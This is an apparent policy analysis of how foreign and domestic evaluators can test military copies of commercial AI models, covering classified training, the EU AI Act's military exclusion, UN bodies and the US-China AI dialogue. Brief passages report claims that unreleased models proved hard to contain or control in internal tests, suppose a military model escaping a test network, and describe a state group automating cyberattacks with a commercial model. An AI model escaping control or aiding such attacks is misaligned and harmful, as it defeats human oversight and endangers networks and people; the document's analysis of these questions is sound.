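If the ruling stands, American companies would find it hard to honour some access agreements, such as one requiring them to restrict or withdraw any model that international evaluators found dangerous. A company that applied that requirement to the Pentagon's copy could become a supply chain risk whatever its motives, and NSPM-11 separately tells agencies to rule out such vendor control. The company would also have no technical means of carrying out the requirement, so the obligation would have to fall on the government.

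### Why training on classified data makes the weights secret

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review first reported the Pentagon's plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data, and beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* includes a long extract from the article. The Pentagon was still discussing the plan, under which it would own the data and company staff with clearances might see some of it in rare cases. According to The Decoder, earlier contracts had allowed training only for older image-recognition models and on commercially available data, and the Pentagon meant to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

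Classified information stays classified when someone copies it into a new form. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights so that its predictions better fit the examples. What the model retains from a surveillance report is spread across a very large number of weights, which also encode everything else it has learned. An official can black out a paragraph in a document, but researchers have no dependable way to find and delete what a model retains from one report. Because a model can sometimes repeat its training data, officials would have to treat the whole file as secretly as the most sensitive material in it.

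After such training, not even the company that built the original model could take the new version back for ordinary commercial use, so models would move easily onto classified networks but rarely back. An inspector could still examine the public model and might be able to confirm that the military version was derived from it.

Engineers could still apply what they learn from classified work to commercial models. For example, an engineer with a security clearance who finds a training method that improves the analysis of satellite images could use that method to train the next commercial model without revealing any image. The public model might then improve because of classified work that no foreign evaluator could examine.

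### What a test of the public model shows about a modified copy

A test result for the public model depends on its weights, its refusals and the tools it had during the test. A government can change any of these, and each change affects the usefulness of the result differently.

Refusals are the simplest case. If a public model declines to help plan a cyberattack, the evaluator learns how its developer trained it to behave but little about whether it could do the task. A copy without the refusal training may do the task well or fail at it.

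Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon wanted a copy of this kind. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document numbered P00003. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The documents don't establish what OpenAI agreed to, but by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed the clause. Even if a foreign government had the full contract, it would not know how often the deployed model refuses.

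Further training is harder to allow for. The official who described the classified training plan expected it to make models more accurate and effective at certain tasks. Those would mostly be military tasks on secret material, which foreign evaluators cannot set. An evaluator with white-box access could estimate the improvement by training the commercial model on similar unclassified material and testing it again, much as Biden's memorandum called for the Department of Energy to test some models after extra training. The Pentagon could provide a similar estimate by publishing the results of its planned trial on unclassified data. Either estimate might be too low for a military with better data and more computing power.

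Adding tools to a model can change what it achieves without changing its weights. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites an operation in late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about 30 targets. The group used a commercially available model and automated most of the work with its own scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, use other programs and act on the results. Testing the model through an ordinary chat window would have revealed little about the danger of that combination. RUSI notes that AI companies accept that many of their test results are sensitive to scaffolding.

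Government copies can also have fewer tools than the public version. An official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, and blamed the difference on its lack of software connections, agents and access to email. This is one person's impression, and the models differed as well as the tools, so the twelvefold gap does not measure the effect of either, but it does show that a military user may get much less from a leading model than the public does.

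Outsiders can misjudge the tools even on an unclassified system. That official complained in September of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, although the Pentagon had announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them there. The official and the Pentagon may have meant different things by "agents", or access may have varied between offices. Outsiders have even less information about the classified networks. In March Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent on those networks and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Her description may be out of date, because the Pentagon has since changed most of the models.

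A public test is therefore most useful as a rough minimum for what the military copy can do. If the commercial model can find a serious flaw in a piece of software, a copy with the same weights and equally good tools probably can too. The copy may also find flaws that the commercial model misses, because it may have further training or better tools. A rival government is mainly worried about how strong the military version could be, which a minimum does not show. Even the minimum holds only if the evaluator knows which version the military is running and has tested the same one.

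### Classified testing by the American government

The American government can examine these models, including those sold to the public, much more closely than a foreign evaluator could. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is housed in NIST, the standards agency. On 5 May 2026, four days after the Pentagon's agreements, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre can test the companies' models before and after release. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

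Two terms of these agreements are directly relevant to modified copies. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so its evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets, such as whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. Evaluators from across the government may take part.

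Many of them come from the agencies that might use the models, and they give CAISI regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security among the founding members in 2024. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The subjects it covers include conventional military capabilities and nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. Defence officials can therefore learn from civilian tests roughly how a commercial model would perform in military use.

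CAISI's announcement does not mention foreign evaluators. They can still make their own arrangements with companies, as the UK's institute did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but people without American clearances cannot join a classified test or, in general, read its results. The model tested may be an ordinary commercial product covered by a civilian-only agreement. The American government would then have much deeper test results for that model than the foreign government, which would not know what its own results lacked.

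Washington can also cut off access to the public version. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily comply without suspending access for all customers, so it did that. Read literally, the order also covered the staff of every foreign testing institute, including those of close allies. The government was concerned about a flaw that adversaries might exploit to get round the model's safeguards, which is the kind of problem outside testers look for. An access arrangement that depends on a company's goodwill could therefore stop overnight, for reasons unconnected with the company or the evaluator.

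### Stronger models that companies have not released

One argument for a civilian-only agreement is that it would still cover the most capable systems, because companies build them and the military buys them. The Pentagon's conduct supports this. When it gave up Claude, it turned to ChatGPT and Grok, with no suggestion that it had a comparable model of its own. Michael told reporters that relying on one supplier had been a mistake because that supplier might have fallen behind the leading companies. A government with a stronger model of its own would have little reason to worry about that. A secret state project could still exist, but the public evidence mostly suggests that the military depends on industry.

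Even if that is right, testing public models may not cover the strongest ones. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that researchers have found these difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

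Mills's sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. But there is firmer evidence for the gap itself. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. The model appears to be more powerful than Mythos, then the company's best, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

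These models are not military systems, so a national security exclusion would not cover them. A civilian-only agreement might still miss them if it covered only products on sale. An agreement that covered every model above some level of capability, released or not, would include them, but companies would resist opening their most valuable secrets to foreign evaluators, and American officials would probably support the companies. If the two companies kept their best models in-house, tests of public models would reveal less and less about the most advanced ones.

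Internal models matter for the military question because a government can get them before the public does. On 1 May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with significant abilities in cyber operations that was not yet public. The Pentagon was then trying to remove Anthropic from its systems. A foreign evaluator who tested every model on public sale would have missed the one that an American intelligence agency was reportedly using. An agency could also get a model that the company never releases, and foreign evaluators would never have a chance to test it.

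## European and United Nations rules that stop at military use

American and British testing institutes have access to commercial models because the companies agree to it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access and fine companies that refuse, but the Act excludes military systems. A Council of Europe treaty and two new United Nations bodies also exclude military systems, though neither the treaty nor the bodies give anyone access to any model.

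Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. It may do so if the information it has gathered does not settle whether the company is meeting its obligations, or if it is investigating "systemic risks", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risks if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), as the Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

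In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what access to a model the Commission can request. It may ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", or for more than employees have. It can require the company to switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators did. These powers amount to white-box access, and they cover American companies that sell in Europe. American officials may well count them among the "gray-zone methods" that NSM-25 warned about.

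### What "exclusively" covers

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the particular sale or use, so the same system can be exempt in one office and regulated in another. The type of organisation makes no difference, so the exclusion covers a private contractor doing surveillance for an intelligence agency but not a defence ministry doing civilian work.

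The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* web page describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for these purposes, which does not quite match the law. Article 2(3) covers use "with or without modification", so an office program is exempt when an army uses it. A program designed only for the army loses its exemption when the police start using it.

Recital 24 contains much of the detail. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. According to Recital 24, the Act covers a military system if somebody uses it for another purpose, "temporarily or permanently". For example, if an army lends a program that analyses drone images to a civilian rescue service for a week after a flood, the Act applies to that week's work, and the rescue service must make sure the program complies. The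 Commission adds in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) that compliance must be verified before the civilian use begins.

A company that offers a system for both exempt and non-exempt purposes from the start must comply with the Act. The Commission gives the example of a system for identifying people at a distance, sold for both police work and national security. An intelligence agency that buys the system can still use it for intelligence work without the Act applying to that use.

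Moving an AI system from civilian to military use is much easier than the reverse, and it matters more for an access agreement. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act allows a ministry to take a system from the civilian market, alter it and use it for defence, and the Act does not require the ministry to tell the Commission.

The Commission's guidelines cite rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that member states define their own essential security interests but cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security. The court has held that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside the term. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, remain subject to the Act. Under these rulings, a judge could reject a government's claim that a system serves national security, whereas neither American memorandum gives outsiders an enforceable right. But someone would first have to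 know that the system existed, and a court case would be slower than an inspection.

### Systems and models

Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while the Commission's power of access concerns general-purpose models. According to Recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The duties on general-purpose models fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, and they begin when the model is placed on that market. The rules on systems govern most of what customers later do with the model.

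Two neighbouring exclusions, for scientific research and for development work before a product reaches the market, cover "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could argue that the drafters would have named models in the military exclusion too if they had meant to exclude them, and that the exclusion therefore does not affect a model provider's duties.

The military exclusion may also omit models because it was written before the rules on general-purpose models. ECNL (2022), a civil society group that works on non-profit law, quotes an early version from a compromise text by Slovenia, which chaired the EU's Council of ministers in late 2021. That version already referred to AI systems, which were all the draft law regulated at the time. Legislators could have added models when they amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they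 left the wording unchanged.

A government that wanted to keep a military model from the Commission could also rely on the first sentence of Article 2(3), under which the Act shall not "in any event" affect member states' powers over national security. That sentence mentions neither systems nor models, so it could cover both. Only the Court of Justice can decide authoritatively whether it does.

### One model, two customers

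Suppose a French company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It sells the model to the public, then trains a copy further on military material and sells the copy to the French defence ministry.

The public version of the model is above the threshold for systemic risk, and if the AI Office has grounds for an evaluation, the Commission can demand the weights and test them as thoroughly as the company's own engineers could.

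Once the ministry has connected the copy to its databases and given officers an interface, it has an AI system that it uses exclusively for defence. The Commission therefore cannot use the Act to examine how officers use the system, what it is connected to or how well it works.

The modified weights are the hard case. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission treats any later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the provider is specialising the model for a particular task. On that view, the ministry's copy and the public version are one model, and a request for access to "the model" could arguably include both. The company would reply that it sold the copy only for defence, that the reasons for the military exclusion apply to weights as much as to finished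 systems, and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

The ministry would probably not take on a provider's duties if it did the extra training itself. According to Orrick, a customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only after using more than a third of the original computing, here 10²⁵ operations. Training a model to stop refusing requests, or to read military reports, would normally take far less. Even above the threshold, the ministry would probably avoid those duties by keeping the copy to itself, since a provider is someone who places a model on the market. Whether the same change to the weights is open to a Commission request could therefore depend on whose staff ran the training.

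The Commission could reasonably argue for seeing the copy that the company trained, but it seems unlikely to try. The French government would object on national security grounds, and the company might no longer hold a usable copy. A dispute could still arise by accident. The Commission may ask for access to the servers that host the public model, and if the military copy is on the same servers, evaluating the public model could expose it. A careful company would keep the two on separate servers from the beginning, which would also make the military copy harder for anyone else to find.

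If the customer were the Pentagon, the Act would not cover the copy because it would never reach the EU market. A separate clause of Article 2(3) exempts systems that run abroad but whose output people use in the EU solely for military purposes. An American system could therefore send target analysis to a NATO headquarters in Belgium without coming under the Act.

Whether the AI Act covers a model that a company keeps entirely to itself is also disputed. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides and concludes that the question remains open. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company whose staff use an unreleased model to build its next product might not qualify for this exemption. The answer affects whether the Commission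 could examine the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The reasons for the exclusion and the objections to it

Recital 24 gives two legal grounds for the exclusion. The first is that national security remains "the sole responsibility of Member States" under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, so the EU could not simply have decided to inspect its members' armies. The second is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

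The first reason is legally strong, but the second is weaker if the aim is to learn what a model can do. International law forbids armies from attacking civilians, whatever software they use, but it has no general rule requiring them to show anyone that software before using it.

Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exclusion goes further than the treaties allow. In a 2020 ruling on government orders that made phone and internet companies keep their customers' data, the Court of Justice held that only purely governmental activity is exempt from EU law, and that EU law applies when a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field it covers. Article 2(3), however, exempts private companies as well as public bodies. Since the treaties override ordinary legislation, the court could narrow the exclusion. A case about a commercial model might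 not be the best basis for doing so, because a company that chooses to sell to a ministry is in a different position from one ordered to hand over data.

Vogiatzoglou also doubts that companies will use the exclusion much, since building a separate system only for national security customers might not be profitable. That seems less convincing for general-purpose models, because a company can adapt a finished model for a small fraction of its original cost, and the Pentagon's agreements show that plenty of companies are willing to sell.

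National security is hard to tell apart from public security, which the Act does cover. The court treats a threat to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, and a threat to public security as general and permanent. As Vogiatzoglou points out, when a company puts a system on sale, it cannot know which kind of threat its customers will use it against. Governments can therefore interpret "national security" broadly, for instance to include border control.

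*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) collects complaints about systems with both military and civilian uses. Given Recital 24 and the Commission's examples, Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, overstated the problem when he told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address these systems. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi made a better complaint. He argued that when a military system enters civilian life, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model. If the model was trained on classified reports, the maker may not be allowed to give regulators that information.

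Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, disputed that military AI goes ungoverned, arguing that procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. Those standards may well keep bad systems out of an army, but the buyer applies them, and foreign governments learn nothing from them.

The EU also does not follow the systems it pays for. The European Defence Fund put €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, a project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The Spanish company Indra leads the project and also sells IndraMind, a product for both defence and civil infrastructure. Besliu found no sign that work from one had been used in the other, but also found no EU institution with the authority to track such systems after a project ends.

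How much military AI these exclusions cover is unknown well beyond the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exclusions across its sample. Rules for defence AI are often unpublished, so their "absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the Convention. It also does not require countries to apply the Convention to national security activities, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.

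The AI convention's national security clause is therefore narrower than the EU's, at least as written. Vogiatzoglou still finds it hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, also created by the Council of Europe, has no such exclusion. A person harmed by an intelligence agency's AI could rely on that older convention in court. Neither treaty would do much to help a government worried about a neighbour's models, since the AI convention sets principles but creates no inspectors who could ask to see a model.

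### The United Nations' separate tracks

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days. Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides that the activities of both "are limited to the non-military domain".

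Negotiators tightened this wording between drafts. In the third draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (June 2025), the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. By the United Nations draft of 17 July, negotiators had changed "focuses on" to "limited to" and extended the limit to the two bodies' activities. The earlier wording might have let the panel discuss a military system in passing. The final version makes that much harder, although the limit appears in the preamble, which normally explains a resolution and does not give instructions.

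Excluding military use makes little difference to the panel's access to models, because the panel has no power to request one from a company or a state. Its task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in one annual report, which must not prescribe policy. It could presumably still report published research on what commercial models can do in a cyberattack, and readers could draw their own conclusions about armies that run the same models. But there is hardly any published research on military copies for the panel to synthesise.

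The UN discusses military AI in a separate process. In December 2024, the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, reports that the Secretary-General published a first report on military AI in 2025 and that the assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. So far this work has produced principles and discussion. Outside the UN, about a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit agreed on a declaration about military AI, but the United States and China declined to join, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

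Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to proposing inspections at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A testing regime would need access to models, but the reports do not mention weights or who would do the testing.

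The next day Guterres told the Security Council that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he discussed AI that selects targets and the danger of connecting AI to nuclear command systems. He also called for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced models. For the battlefield, he instead proposed a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The speech, as reported, included no proposal that would give evaluators access to military models.

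Guterres wants governments to use the panel and the dialogue to build this cooperation, but neither mandate covers military use. The General Assembly may reconsider their terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, two months before the deadline Guterres set for the framework.

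## The United States and China: the 2026 dialogue on advanced AI

The new United Nations bodies on AI cannot address military uses, and the two leading AI powers have mostly dealt with each other directly. In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. An American official also announced an understanding about military decisions. No published text gives either government access to the other's models.

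### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led for China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries played supporting roles. Neither account lists a defence ministry, though the lists may be incomplete.

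Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The understanding applies to some of the most secret systems either country has, and neither can verify that the other is complying.

The Geneva channel lapsed after the change of US president. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system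 to China* that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled out discussing export controls on AI chips, a subject Beijing has long wanted to reopen.

China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade and finance officials had therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and security staff handled in 2024. They could agree on a channel quickly, but they have no authority over military models in either country.

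Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

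The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed on, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text defines its term. The two governments probably mean the same thing, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition the channel would cover hardly any existing systems.

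China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes the memorandum as a separate item and says the Chinese statement gave little detail. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that Trump said within days of the summit that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies.

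### Testing practices and the Shenzhen statement

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

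The two governments would exchange testing methods. American officials might explain how they test whether a model can break into a computer network, and Chinese officials could then run a similar test on Chinese models. Each government would still evaluate its own models. The phrase "before their release" also suits commercial products better than military ones, because an army can put a model into service without releasing it. Bessent may not have intended that distinction.

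The Shenzhen statement on military AI also comes from Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither country should launch a major operation without a human involved.

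The first of these versions would prohibit a drone from picking and attacking a single truck by itself, but the others probably would not. The last would allow a commander to approve an offensive and leave AI to choose every target in it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

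China's published account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should improve communication on AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment. Xi's wording is broad enough to include what Bessent described, so the accounts do not contradict each other. But anyone who wanted to hold China to a rule about military operations could cite only an American official's television interview. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said the two leaders had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

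It is unclear what happened to the November session of the dialogue. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the leaders' conversation, or talks held alongside it, as the promised session. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither a session nor the incident channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the talks should cover next, still had a caption saying the next dialogue was set for November. Neither government appears to have published a list of participants or any results. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

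The Shenzhen understanding is narrower than the declaration on military AI that 35 countries signed nine months earlier, in February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. That declaration set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment and thorough testing. Its signatories also agreed to share information about their national oversight, only where this was consistent with national security. The United States and China attended but did not sign, though both had endorsed a vaguer call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. Even the A Coruña declaration would not have given foreign testers access to military models, because it was not binding and each signatory could decide what its security allowed it to share.

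### Incidents in classified systems

The September statements leave open whether a government would have to report an incident in a classified system. If an American military model escaped from a test network and started probing computers in China, nothing in the statements would require Washington to report it or exempt Washington from reporting it.

The wording of the American proposal could support reporting an escaped military model, since such an escape would plainly be a national security event. Bessent's description of the channel, as reported, was not limited to commercial products, and Greer showed in the case of chips that negotiators would announce an exclusion when they wanted one. But both governments have strict secrecy rules that apply unless someone overrides them, and a channel that trade officials negotiated may lack the authority to do that. Under the planned military memorandum,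 such an incident might instead go through the armed forces' own channel.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the talks on the Chinese side, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The countries still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one of them failed to report. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

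The two governments may not agree on what counts as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian suggests starting with what counts as a major risk and which behaviour shows that a model is seriously out of control. It also mentions damage to public trust from deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). Chinese officials might use an emergency channel over a politically embarrassing video, but American officials probably would not.

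### Confidence-building without inspection

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. They are meant to reduce tension and the risk that a conflict starts or grows by accident. Lonergan argues that people should not judge them as arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

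The lack of inspection is less of a failing than it may seem, because some of the most useful Cold War measures worked without it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The promise covered their most closely guarded weapons but did not require either country to show the other a warhead. In principle, an AI incident channel could therefore extend beyond civilian systems.

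Such a promise can work because the country that has the accident often wants to report it. If a Chinese military program accidentally spread into an American electricity company's network, American officials might well mistake it for the start of an attack. A prompt call from Beijing, with technical details to help the company remove the program, could prevent retaliation. The newsletter aisafetychina, which covers Chinese work on AI safety, reports a similar warning from a Tsinghua University scholar, who fears that governments could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and favours incident channels, technical exchanges on evaluation, and joint exercises simulating emergencies.

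The American officials would have to decide whether to believe the call. A government that had launched a real attack could make the same call to gain time. Details that let the victim stop the program would make the call more convincing, but they would also reveal how a secret weapon works. Beijing would have the most reason to call if it expected Washington to trace the program anyway, and much less reason if nobody outside China was likely to notice.

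For the same reason, a year without an alert could mean either that the two countries had no serious incidents or that they kept them secret. Alerts also don't show how many military models a country has or how capable they are. They can reduce the danger from a particular accident, but a government that wants to know whether its rival is pulling ahead needs another source of information.

Human control over military decisions would be hard to verify even with full access to the models. Whether a person must approve a strike depends on orders, software settings and how much time the officer has to think, and a commander could change any of these without altering the weights. An inspector would need to see how the forces operate, which a military would be very reluctant to show a rival.

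### The civilian boundary in Chinese law

Chinese secrecy law gives officials wide discretion over what foreigners may examine. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the national legislature revised in 2024, covers economic development, science and technology as well as defence and the armed forces. Officials could therefore classify work at a commercial AI company even if it had no military customer. The secrecy authorities decide unclear cases, and a foreign inspector could not challenge their decisions, just as nobody outside the American government can use NSPM-11 to challenge an American agency.

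China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use such models without offering them to the public, which would leave out most military use and much internal use by companies. If Beijing modelled a civilian-only agreement on these rules, the agreement would cover public chatbots but not the private systems of the army or the AI companies.

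Chinese officials have been willing to discuss the dangers of military AI in general terms. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that such systems could lead to "strategic miscalculation" and escalation. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the ruling party. They therefore have reason to want safe domestic models even without American cooperation, and perhaps a further reason not to let foreigners study how those models handle political questions.

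### Military-civil fusion and the American contracts

American officials often argue that a boundary between civilian and military AI means less in China because of military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and defence research. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to direct it. The National Intelligence Law of the same year requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. On this view, any Chinese company that passes an inspection could be made to hand its model to the army the next day.

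The Chinese military uses commercial models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the armed forces had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not stop anyone from downloading the published weights. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that referred to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The notices are weaker evidence than a system in service, because they show only what military offices wanted to buy. Both companies had published their weights, so the military did not need a special policy to obtain the models.

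Studies of military-civil fusion differ on how far private companies are involved. Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argued that American officials had mistaken an ambition for an achievement and that many private companies had little to do with the military. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found more involvement when they studied 2,857 AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. The policy may have made real progress between the two studies, although the later one also had much better data.

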